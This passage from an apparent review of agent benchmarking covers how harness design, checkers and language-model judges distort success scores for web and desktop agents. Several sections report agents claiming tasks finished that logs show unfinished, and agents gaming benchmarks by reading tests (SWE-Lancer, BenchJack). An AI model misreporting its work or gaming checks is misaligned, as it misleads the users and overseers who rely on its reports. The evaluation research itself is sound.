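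| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large reasoning budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | Accepts no images |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | Accepts no images |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two gpt-oss models score about the same on office tasks when they are given the accessibility tree. When they are given HTML, Gemini scores 18 points higher than the larger gpt-oss model and 29 points higher than the smaller one. The gap that a benchmark measures between these models would therefore depend on which format it used.

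Enomoto and colleagues examined the failed actions to find the reason. Their HTML included layout information, such as which elements lie on top of others, and the stronger models made fewer clicks that another element blocked. The smaller gpt-oss model more often referred to elements that didn't exist, apparently because it lost track of the long input. The layout explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it by removing the layout information.

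Even how the harness formats the same information can affect an agent's success. Replacing HTML's tags with indentation lowered Gemini's success rate from 56.7% to 48.2% and the smaller gpt-oss model's from 27.6% to 14.8%. All of these results come from one office platform, so the best format may differ elsewhere.

### Screen against command line

Comparisons of graphical and command-line control are harder to interpret, because the two kinds of agent have usually faced different tasks and checkers. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds the same 440 desktop tasks, starting states and checkers, and worded the tasks to favour neither method. Some agents received screenshots and could use only a mouse and keyboard. The others had to make their changes through ready-made commands for each application. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen and 24.3%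 through commands. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% and 24.3%, respectively.

The screen's advantage in these figures depended heavily on the quality of the commands, which were incomplete and could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the tasks' checks. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair and extend the commands, GPT-5.5's success rate with them rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The repairs drew on the checkers' own requirements, so the higher figure is closer to a ceiling than to what a user could expect. The harnesses also differed, since the command-line agents ran in the coding tools Codex and Claude Code.

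Each interface also suits different tasks. Every command-line agent completed a four-page diagram of a software system, while every screen agent failed. The recorded runs show screen agents reaching their step limit with only part of the diagram drawn. When the task was to add four chapter labels to a sound recording, every screen agent succeeded and every command-line agent failed.

The tasks were adapted from *OpenComputer* (2026), which also compares screen and command-line agents on 343 tasks. There, the command-line agent could also write scripts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 67.2% of the tasks this way, compared with only 25.2% using the ready-made commands of Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. Scripting probably accounts for much of the gap, but not necessarily all of it, because the task sets differ. In *OpenComputer*, screen agents succeeded more often than the command-line agent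 but were slower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 622 seconds per task through the screen and 141 from the command line.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that three command-line agents all beat three screen agents on phone tasks and needed about half as many steps. But its 45 tasks were meant to favour the command line, and the agents also used different models. One command-line agent used Claude Opus 4.7, while the screen agents used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

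Those studies replaced one interface with another. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a command line in addition to the screen, and tested the same models on 244 OSWorld tasks with and without it. GPT-5.5 improved from 66.8% to 68.0%, a gain of three tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model that the team had trained to combine the two interfaces improved from 23.4% to 40.2%, a gain of 41 tasks. The prompt for the command-line runs also included the location of the task's file, so the command line may not be the only cause of either gain.

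One reason for the small gains may be that models often don't use their tools. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a finding from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld with direct tool calls, that even strong models used the tools on only 36.3% of tasks. A benchmark that offers extra tools therefore also tests whether a model uses them when they would help.

### Steps, memory and prompts

Agents with similar observations and actions can still differ in the rest of the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists design decisions such as what goes into each prompt, how to handle errors, when to shorten the history and when to stop. In its programming example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code.

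Miyai and colleagues ran the same models in two web harnesses, BrowserGym and AgentOccam. GPT-5 scored 48.3% in BrowserGym and 45.1% in AgentOccam, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The differences were much larger on particular kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25 of the 65 tasks that involve several sites in BrowserGym, but only two in AgentOccam. BrowserGym has commands for switching tabs and opening a chosen address, which AgentOccam lacks. It also has the model write down what to remember at every step, while AgentOccam relies on summaries unless the model decides to take a note. Either difference could explain the result. In a smaller test of 102 tasks, GPT-5's success rate in BrowserGym fell from 50.0% to 19.6% when it had to act by writing Python code.

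Both harnesses limited agents to 50 steps, but BrowserGym allowed several actions per step and AgentOccam only one. Agents in BrowserGym could therefore take more actions in total.

Step limits can also change the gap between models' scores. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1%, 35.8% and 35.6% with the same limits, so the newer model's lead grew from 16 percentage points to 22 and then 27. Scores under a short limit mostly reflect whether an agent can work quickly, while scores under a long one depend more on whether it notices mistakes and recovers from them.

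Memory can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. When Enomoto and colleagues added the observations from the previous four steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget improved from 28.5% to 39.4%, while GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort gained only three points. The models tended to repeat their last action less often when they had a history, which suggests that the history helped them keep track of their progress. But models may not use an optional memory aid. Miyai and colleagues told GPT-5 about a page where it could keep notes, and it used the page in only 12 of 169 memory-intensive tasks.

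Prompts can supply knowledge that an agent would otherwise have to discover. Miyai and colleagues gave agents tips about each site, such as which order status means a parcel is not yet out for delivery. More detailed help doesn't always raise the score. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added step-by-step directions to 176 screen tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, though its average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The directions apparently saved it some searching, but its main difficulty was carrying out the steps.

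Changing the harness can affect cost more clearly than success. *StateAct* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0 with a harness that relies on program state first and screenshots second. The model completed 26.9% of the tasks, 6.3 points (about seven tasks) more than with the reference harness, while the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) argues that researchers seldom know whether changing the harness affects a score more than rerunning the same one does. On one benchmark it cites, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. Most of those results came from single runs. Connecting a harness poorly to a benchmark can affect scores far more. In another study the paper cites, one harness scored 19.1% with minimal connecting software and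 73.4% with the full version. These examples come from terminal work and other agent tasks, but web harnesses also need connecting software.

### One common format or each system's best

Some benchmark makers want every agent to use a computer as a person does, through a screen, mouse and keyboard. *OS-Omni* uses screenshots in all its main experiments because every platform has a screen, while accessibility data may be incomplete or missing. On desktops, it also bars agents from running shell commands or using the clipboard. *OSWorld 2.0* likewise focuses on how agents operate graphical interfaces. The main advantage of giving all agents the same inputs and actions is that none can outscore the others merely by having better tools. The results are also relevant to programs that people can use only through the screen.

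Other developers let their systems use whatever works best. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), command-line actions made up 55.1% of that agent's actions on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark meant to test the use of graphical interfaces. The cost savings in *StateAct* are a good argument for this approach, since few users would pay nine times as much for an agent that works through the screen.

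Giving every model the same format can also favor some models over others. The WorkArena results show that the choice between accessibility trees and HTML can determine whether two models look equal. Even when every model must work from screenshots and act through the mouse and keyboard, the way it issues those actions can vary. *EnvOS* (2026) notes that on OSWorld 2.0, Claude models use Anthropic's computer-use tool, while other models control the mouse by writing Python code.

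When each system uses its best format, the score doesn't show which ability led to success, as with scripts on OSWorld. To support the claim that one model is better than another at operating unfamiliar software, researchers need to compare them in the same format, and preferably in several, since rankings can change between formats. Someone choosing a product needs each system's best result, along with its cost and speed. In either case, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends reporting a web agent's success together with its observations, actions, memory policy and number of retries.

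The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard follows part of this advice. Besides the category for models without extra channels, it has separate columns for the step limit, the use of an accessibility tree, coding actions and multiple attempts at each task. The column for attempts is especially useful for comparing models. When Agent S3 made one attempt at each task, it scored 62.6% with GPT-5 and 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. When it made ten attempts with GPT-5, it scored 69.9%. Without the column, a reader could compare 69.9% with 66.0% and conclude that GPT-5 was the better model for this agent.

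Coding actions seem to matter less in at least one leaderboard comparison. UiPath's agent, which doesn't use them, scored 67.1% with Claude Opus 4.5, about the same as single attempts by Agent S3, which does. The two harnesses differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of coding actions.

The leaderboard has no columns for cost, prompts or memory, and most of its entries come from a single run. But the OSWorld team publishes the verified trajectories and normally requires entrants to let it disclose how their agents work, so readers can check whether a particular success came from clicking or from a script.

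## Success checked by a program

Most web and app benchmarks use a program, called a checker, to decide whether an agent completed the task. The checker applies a rule that the benchmark's makers wrote in advance. It costs little to run and usually gives the same verdict on the same evidence. Its main weakness is that the makers have to foresee every acceptable and unacceptable outcome, and any they overlook can lead to a false negative or a false positive.

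### Five kinds of check

Mind2Web compares an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, so it penalises other routes to the same goal. If the demonstrator opened a train timetable from a menu, an agent that reaches the same timetable through the search box loses marks. Comparing actions can also accept a failed run, because it doesn't check how the website responds. On a live shopping site, an agent could repeat every click of a recorded purchase and pass even though the item has sold out.

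For tasks that end in an answer, the checker can compare the agent's text with a reference. Exact matching rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. *DetourBench* (2026) compares agents' actions with the minimum a task needs. In an audit before its release, exact matching had wrongly failed 38 of 61 runs because it treated equivalent citation formats as different answers. A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer, so if the answer is "4 March", an agent that lists every day in March will pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks by printing the whole database. They also estimate that WebArena's tolerance of extra text, together with errors by the language model that grades some answers, inflates success by 1.4 to 5.2%.

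Other checkers compare the address of a page with a reference address or, as Miyai and colleagues describe, read a chosen element of the page after the agent has finished. Addresses often include codes unrelated to the task, such as a session number, so a strict comparison will fail an agent that is on the right page with a different code. Element checks can also fail after a redesign, which is a particular problem on live sites. Checkers can also pass a run that should fail. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the guide to the corrected release of WebArena, describes an agent that should have retrieved some data but only opened the page that contained them. The original checker passed the run because it checked only the page the agent had reached.

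Checks of a database or a machine's state are closer to what users care about, because they test the orders, files or settings that the agent leaves behind. These checks can still be too strict. Suppose an agent has to add up a column of expenses, and the checker looks for the total in cell B12. If the agent leaves a blank row and puts the right total in B13, it fails, though most users would be satisfied.

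A state check can also accept failed runs if it reads the wrong state. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a fault to τ-bench, whose agents act through tool calls. τ-bench's checker takes a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it, then resets the database and carries out the reference solution to find the correct final state. Its own verdict is correct because it uses the fingerprint, but it never restores the agent's version of the database. Chen's harness scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database contained the result of the reference solution, whatever the agent had done.

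The harness recorded success in 94.3% of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, the figure fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. Chen describes the error as a failure of integration between two pieces of software. Scores from τ-bench's own program were unaffected, because it uses the first verdict and doesn't read the database again.

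Event logs record what happens during a run, such as the choice of a city or a browser's request to save a post. A check based on these logs can miss correct work done in a different way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can create a forum post without going through the browser. The corrected release of WebArena checks for the request that a browser would have sent, so it fails the run even though the post exists.

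A log can also contain the right entries for a failed run. If the instruction is to get an invoice approved and then send it to the customer, a checker that ignores order will pass an agent that sends it first and asks for approval afterwards. An entry also may not show that an action took effect. CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, passed runs if a particular command appeared in the database log, even when the database had not executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

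### How errors change a score

The effect of these errors depends on how good the agent is. Let *p* be the share of runs that truly succeed. The false-negative rate is the share of those correct runs that the checker rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts. The benchmark will then report:

recorded success = *p*(1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − *p*)(false-positive rate)

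The recorded success rate includes both the correct runs and the failed runs that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker rejects 10% of correct runs (false negatives) and accepts 5% of failed runs (false positives). An agent that truly succeeds on 40% of tasks then has a recorded success rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%. An agent that truly succeeds on 90% has a recorded rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%.

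| True success | Correct runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Recorded success | Correct runs as a share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 39% | 7% |
| 90% | 9 in 100 | 0.5 in 100 | 81.5% | 49% |

The same checker lowers the weaker agent's score by one point and the stronger agent's by 8.5 points. The weaker agent fails often, so false positives restore most of the points it loses. The stronger agent has few failures that the checker could mistake for successes, so it loses nine points and regains only half a point. A perfect agent would score 90% with this checker.

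Near the top of the scale, the checker's mistakes also account for many of an agent's recorded failures. Almost half of the stronger agent's recorded failures are correct runs. If a developer halved the agent's true failure rate, from 10% to 5%, its recorded failure rate would fall only from 18.5% to 14.25%, a reduction of less than a quarter.

The formula can correct the scores on a whole leaderboard only if the error rates are the same for every agent, and they may not be. An agent that usually writes dates in full will lose more under exact matching than one that uses the reference format. Chen's corrections varied by up to ten points between agents, so subtracting an average error from every score would have left some agents in the wrong order.

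### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong and colleagues examined 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks to estimate how often runs are wrongly recorded as failures. The runs came from OSWorld's corrected release and from AgentRewardBench, a collection for testing language-model judges. The five benchmarks include VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena in which agents need to understand images, and AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web.

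GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed all 150 runs, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs where the models' labels differed on the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 where they matched. A majority vote settled disagreements. The final labels for the other 46 runs came only from the two models.

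| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts, with false negatives accounting for 10.7% of failures and broken tasks for 4.7%. In one false negative, WebArena's checker rejected an agent that had correctly listed the five posts, among the top ten in a forum, that recommended a single book. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. An OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

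The small samples make it risky to rank the benchmarks. The reviewers found no errors in WorkArena's sample of 24, perhaps because its checkers read records and fields in the office platform directly. But a sample that size could contain no errors even if 5% or 10% of WorkArena's recorded failures were wrong.

The reviewers' agreement was modest. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the runs they both saw, but most of those runs were clear failures, so the groups would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.59 between the two human groups and only 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. On the same 104 runs, Claude marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong, while one human group marked 20.2% as wrong.

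Agreement would probably have been higher on an ordinary sample, because this one included every run that had divided the models. Even so, the estimate depends partly on who reviews the runs. Dong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0% for the share of wrong verdicts, which accounts for chance in the selection of runs but not for differences between reviewers.

Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight of the checker's false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. A text log may record that an agent clicked "Save" without showing that the new file appeared on the desktop. If a benchmark publishes only text logs, outsiders can miss some of its checker's mistakes and overestimate the checker's accuracy.

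### From a share of failures to an error rate

In the audit, 10.7% of the runs recorded as failures were actually correct. This differs from the checker's false-negative rate, which is the share of correct runs that it rejected. Calculating that rate from the 10.7% also requires the benchmark's success rate.

Suppose a benchmark records success in 40 of 100 runs, but 10.7% of the 60 recorded failures were correct. The checker then missed about 6.4 successes. If all 40 recorded successes were real, the agent's true success rate is about 46%, and the checker's false-negative rate is 13.8% (6.4 of 46.4 correct runs). If another 4.7% of the recorded failures were due to broken tasks, the agent succeeded on almost 48% of the tasks it could have done.

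If an agent had a recorded success rate of 80% and 10.7% of its recorded failures were again wrong, the checker would miss about 2.1 of 82.1 successes per 100 tasks, a false-negative rate of 2.6%. But that share is unlikely to stay the same as agents improve. As the earlier example shows, when a checker's error rates are constant, a larger share of a strong agent's recorded failures are wrong, because the agent has fewer real failures. Applying the 10.7% to a much stronger agent could therefore greatly underestimate the checker's errors.

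### What reviewers recovered in WebArena-Lite

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026) can show the effect on actual scores. It covers all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. GPT-5.5 attempted them in four settings, always with a memory aid that summarised its progress. In two of the settings, it also received written procedures for most tasks. People then reviewed every run that the original checker had marked as failed.

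| Setting | Recorded successes | After review | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 5.45 |
| Memory and guide, 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 7.27 |
| Memory, 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 8.49 |
| Memory and guide, 25 steps | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 7.27 |

The corrections changed the comparisons as well as the scores. The checker recorded six fewer successes for the agent without a guide when it had 25 steps than when it had 15, but after review the difference was one task. With 15 steps, the agent's recorded score was the same with and without the guide, but its corrected score was three tasks higher with it. Each task was run only once, so any of these differences could be due to chance. But a developer who relied on the recorded scores might have shortened the step limit because of a difference that was mostly checker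 error.

If every recorded success was real, the checker rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the correct runs. Across the four settings, reviewers reversed 47 of 468 recorded failures, or 10%. This is close to the 10.7% in the five-benchmark audit but well below the audit's 21.7% for WebArena. The difference from the WebArena figure could be due to the choice of agents or to chance, since that figure comes from only 23 runs.

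The reviewers reversed a verdict only if there was evidence that the agent had done the task. They gave most weight to the website's own records, then to screenshots, the results of actions and the final answer, and least to the agent's notes, which could not override what had happened on the site. For instance, reviewers accepted harmless extra text and equivalent formats, but not a form the agent had filled in without submitting.

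Two runs show how hard it can be to separate success from failure. In one, the agent worked out the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport, about three hours and 24 minutes, but issued several invalid commands before stopping correctly. The benchmark still recorded an error. In the other, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but never ran it, so it clearly failed. In the first run, the agent found what the user wanted, though knowing how to finish is arguably part of the task.

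### Errors in the runs that pass

Both audits examined only recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise scores. For example, if three of the 51 recorded successes in the strongest WebArena-Lite setting had been false, the corrected total would have been 60 instead of 63. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena overstates success by 1.4 to 5.2%, which suggests that false positives could offset part of the gain. But their estimate covers different agents and the full set of tasks, so it can't simply be subtracted from the gain.

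*ProbeAgent* (2026), a system that builds test tasks to diagnose agents' failures, provides evidence that lenient checkers are easy to write. It first applies two common controls, which require a reference solution to pass and an agent that does nothing to fail. These controls rejected candidates in 349 of 1,451 rounds of construction, and a review of the requirements then rejected candidates in another 638. In 565 rounds, the review found a shortcut that passed the checker without the intended work, and in 255 it found a checker requirement missing from the instruction. A round could have both faults.

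Those were drafts, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the faults are in released benchmarks. They do show why the two controls are not enough. Neither the reference solution nor an idle agent can reveal a shortcut, since neither tries one. *OSWorld 2.0* uses manual review, recorded runs and hostile tests written by coding agents to find loopholes. It separately checks whether rigid rules penalise acceptable work, such as a file with harmless formatting differences.

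### Repairing WebArena's checkers

*WebArena Verified* keeps the original simulated sites but replaces the method for checking success. It reviews all 812 tasks, clarifies vague instructions and corrects checks that did not match the tasks.

One task is to report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. The agent must return its answer in a fixed structure, with separate fields for the type of operation, the outcome and the data. If it writes the months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the checker converts them to full names before comparing them with the reference. It converts dates, prices and coordinates similarly, so it no longer needs to accept any reply that merely contains the right text. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, this matching also replaces the language model that used to grade some answers.

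The other fields address different faults. An agent that opens the right page without retrieving the data will report the wrong type of operation and fail. For an impossible task, the agent has to give a specific reason, such as "not found" or "permission denied", where the original accepted a general "N/A". Because the structure is fixed, an agent can now find the right answer but fail by formatting its reply badly. ServiceNow argues that modern models rarely have trouble with such formats. But in the WebArena-Lite audit, invalid action formats caused nine of GPT-5.5's 102 real failures, so the risk may not be negligible.

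For tasks that involve opening a page or changing something, the checker examines the traffic between the browser and the website. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* gives the example of a sales report for February. The checker looks for a request to the report page with the right start and end dates, and can ignore irrelevant codes in the address. It would correctly fail an agent that typed the dates but never ran the report, because the browser would not have sent the request. Testers can also save the traffic and score the run again later, without starting the websites.

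Traffic checks keep working after most redesigns because they don't depend on where a button is or what it is called. But they can't read the text on a page or inspect data that exist only in the browser. If a shopping site responds to an order with a normal response code but the page says "Not enough stock", a check of only the address and code would count the order as successful.

The repairs in WebArena Verified reduced false negatives by about 11% with one baseline agent. Results reported under that name are not always comparable, because the number of tasks and the checker can differ. *Web$hell* (2026) used the new checker on 789 tasks, because its testers could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. The comparison for Baya covered 581 single-site tasks and combined the new instructions with many of the old checks so that agents could pass without using a browser.

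*WebArena Verified* attributes the original faults to "normal benchmark maturation rather than flaws in the paradigm." There is a good case for this view, because the developers could repair the tasks and checkers one by one while keeping the websites and most of the benchmark's design. A flawed paradigm would have required a different kind of test.

The repaired version of WebArena became public in December 2025, more than two years after the original, according to the release history in *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. In the meantime, researchers compared agents using the faulty checkers. Repairs also become more urgent as agents improve, because the same error rate distorts high scores more than low ones. If a benchmark's makers repair it only after agents approach the top score, earlier comparisons may have been misleading when they mattered most.

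### Checking events as they happen

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) builds event checks into its websites. The six simulated sites, all in Russian, include a hotel service, a grocer and a train ticket seller. Whenever an agent does something relevant, such as choosing a city or adding an item to the basket, the site logs the action and its details. The checker compares the log with a list of required events.

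The task of buying a train ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg has seven conditions. The log must show the right departure city, destination, date, train and fare, then that the ticket was added to the basket and the payment succeeded. An agent that chooses the wrong fare but meets the other six conditions scores zero. For quantities, the checker normally uses the last relevant entry, so an agent that orders two items and then adds a third fails a task that asked for two.

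This approach can detect mistakes that inspecting the final page would miss, but each added condition can also wrongly reject a correct run. If seven conditions each wrongly failed 1% of correct runs, and the errors were independent, the checker would reject almost 7% of correct runs. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that the checks ignore the order of events unless the site enforces it, and that an agent could trigger the right events without understanding the task. They consider this unlikely when a task requires specific items, dates or fares, but they have not tested it by deliberately trying to fool the checker.

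The design also lets researchers change the interface without changing the instruction or the rule for success, because several versions of a control can produce the same event. On the rail site, for example, an agent may have to pick the date from a pop-up calendar, type it or use the browser's own date field, and each version produces the same log entry. If an agent succeeds with the calendar but fails with the date field, the difference is more likely to come from the control than from a misunderstanding of the request.

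The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants made from 25 of them, and 82 of the variants change only one setting. But Emelyanov and colleagues have published no results for individual controls. Their leaderboard combines the originals and variants in one score, so it does not show which controls cause trouble. The variants also raise the share of hotel tasks in that score, from eight of the 65 originals to 45 of all 152 tasks (30%).

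The leaderboard compares the share of tasks each agent claims to have finished with the share it finished according to the log. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna differ greatly between harnesses.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Luna | Claimed finished | Confirmed by the log |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| browser-use | 99.3% | 70.4% |
| Ouroboros, with fresh memory for each task | 86.8% | 79.6% |
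| OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |

The gap is 41 points with OpenManus and about one point with OpenHands. Agents in OpenManus reported finishing at least 97% of the tasks with each of the four models tested, so these reports seem to depend more on how the harness ends a run than on whether the task is complete. Overly strict conditions could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain most of it, because Gemini 3.8 Flash met them on 82.2% of tasks in the same harness.

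Agents can also finish more tasks than they report. In OpenHands, Gemini signaled that it had finished 46.1% of the tasks, but the log showed that it had finished 57.2%. It gave no such signal in 18 of its 87 confirmed successes. A benchmark that relied on these signals would therefore overrate some systems and underrate others.

### Keeping the checker separate

An agent's claim of success is suspect because the agent controls it, and so is anything else the checker relies on that the agent can influence. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, gave agents access to its tests, so an agent could score 100% without solving any task. BenchJack later showed more generally that agents can obtain benchmark scores without doing the tasks.

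Benchmark makers must isolate the checker from the agent it scores, so that the agent cannot read the reference answers, alter the checking program or change the records the checker reads except through the site's normal functions. This matters especially on desktop benchmarks, where the agent may have a terminal on the machine whose files the checker will inspect. Benchmark makers can keep the answers and the checker on another machine and copy the final state there for scoring.

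The separation has to work in both directions, because a checker can also damage the evidence, as in τ-bench. Chen proposes testing that scoring a run does not change the data, that scoring it twice gives the same verdict, and that the order in which runs are scored does not matter. The checker should also accept a known solution and a permitted alternative spelling, and reject a run that accomplishes nothing. When Chen inserted faults into several checkers, the full set of tests caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that it could in principle have distinguished from correct ones.

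## Success judged by a language model

A checker works only if the benchmark's makers can read the result and specify in advance what it should be. Many web tasks don't meet these conditions. An agent that books a table on a live restaurant site changes a database that only the site's owner can read, and a request to summarise a page of reviews has no single right answer. He, Yao and colleagues (2024) could list complete and stable answers for only 22.3% of the 643 tasks in *WebVoyager*. The other tasks required summaries, had too many acceptable answers to list, or depended on changing facts such as flight prices.

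Benchmark makers often use a language model as a judge to decide whether a run succeeded. The judge typically receives the instruction, a selection of screenshots, and the agent's actions or final answer, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. They don't have to write a rule for each task, but the verdict depends on which evidence the judge receives and how well it interprets that evidence.

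### Three judge designs

One task in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. An early screenshot shows the magazine's recommendation and a late one shows the purchase, so a judge needs both.

The WebVoyager judge receives the instruction, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots, but not the list of actions. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) used the last 15 screenshots, while Rosset and colleagues allowed 30. If a task depends on which product a magazine rated best, and the agent read the magazine early in a long run, the screenshots won't include that page and the judge may have to rely on the agent's answer.

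*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which judges agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. A model first lists the key points that the instruction requires. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold. Finally, it judges success from the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, because these answers often contain invented claims and some agents don't give one. This is a weakness when the task is to give the user an answer. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, an agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. A judge that ignores the final answer could easily miss that failure.

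The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft, writes scoring criteria from the instruction alone, before it sees the agent's run. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so a magazine page might support one criterion and an Amazon page another. It scores the criteria first from the agent's text and again with the screenshots, which helps expose claims the agent invented. It then looks for side effects the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the basket, and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took about 65 model calls.

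| Judge | Criteria | Screenshots | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | The instruction itself | The last ones, up to a limit | Final answer |
| WebJudge | Key points from the instruction | Those most relevant to the task | All actions |
| Universal Verifier | Scored criteria from the instruction | Those most relevant to each criterion | All actions and the final answer |

The criteria used to judge success can introduce errors. An early version of the verifier, given a request to find a concert on Eventbrite and the artist's songs on Spotify, added requirements for ticket details and links that were not in the request, so an agent could complete the whole task and still be marked as failing. When a single model call wrote the criteria and scored them, it also tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met, so Rosset and colleagues separated the two steps.

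### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the verdicts match. If an agent fails 94 of 100 tasks, a judge that rejects everything will agree with people 94% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Dong and colleagues used to compare their reviewers, has this formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

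Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each passed runs at random but kept its own overall pass rate. The table shows two invented sets of 100 runs, both with 90% raw agreement.

| | Weak agent | Middling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person and judge both pass the run | 1 | 45 |
| Only the judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail it | 89 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
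| Chance agreement | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.80 |

For the weak agent, the person and the judge each pass 6% of runs. By chance they would agree on 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.7%, of runs, so their actual agreement of 90% is barely above chance. The low kappa is appropriate, since the judge found only one of the six successes and five of its six passes were wrong.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement if one outcome is very common, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* discusses. Suppose a judge misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. Its kappa is 0.90 if half the runs succeed, but 0.67 if only 6% do. Kappas from different sets of runs are therefore hard to compare, and the two error rates are more informative.

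### Experts, judges and checkers on the same runs

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 runs by agents built on four models for *AgentRewardBench*. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and WorkArena++. The team then compared the experts' verdicts with those of 12 language-model judges and the benchmarks' own checkers.

No judge had a precision above 70%, so the experts considered at least three in ten of the runs each judge passed to be failures. The checkers' precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, while the most precise judge passed 83.1%. One false negative involved a question about which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepted only "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name.

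The judges instead erred by crediting agents with things they had not done. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then claimed it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

These opposite errors affect the success rates on WebArena:

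| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
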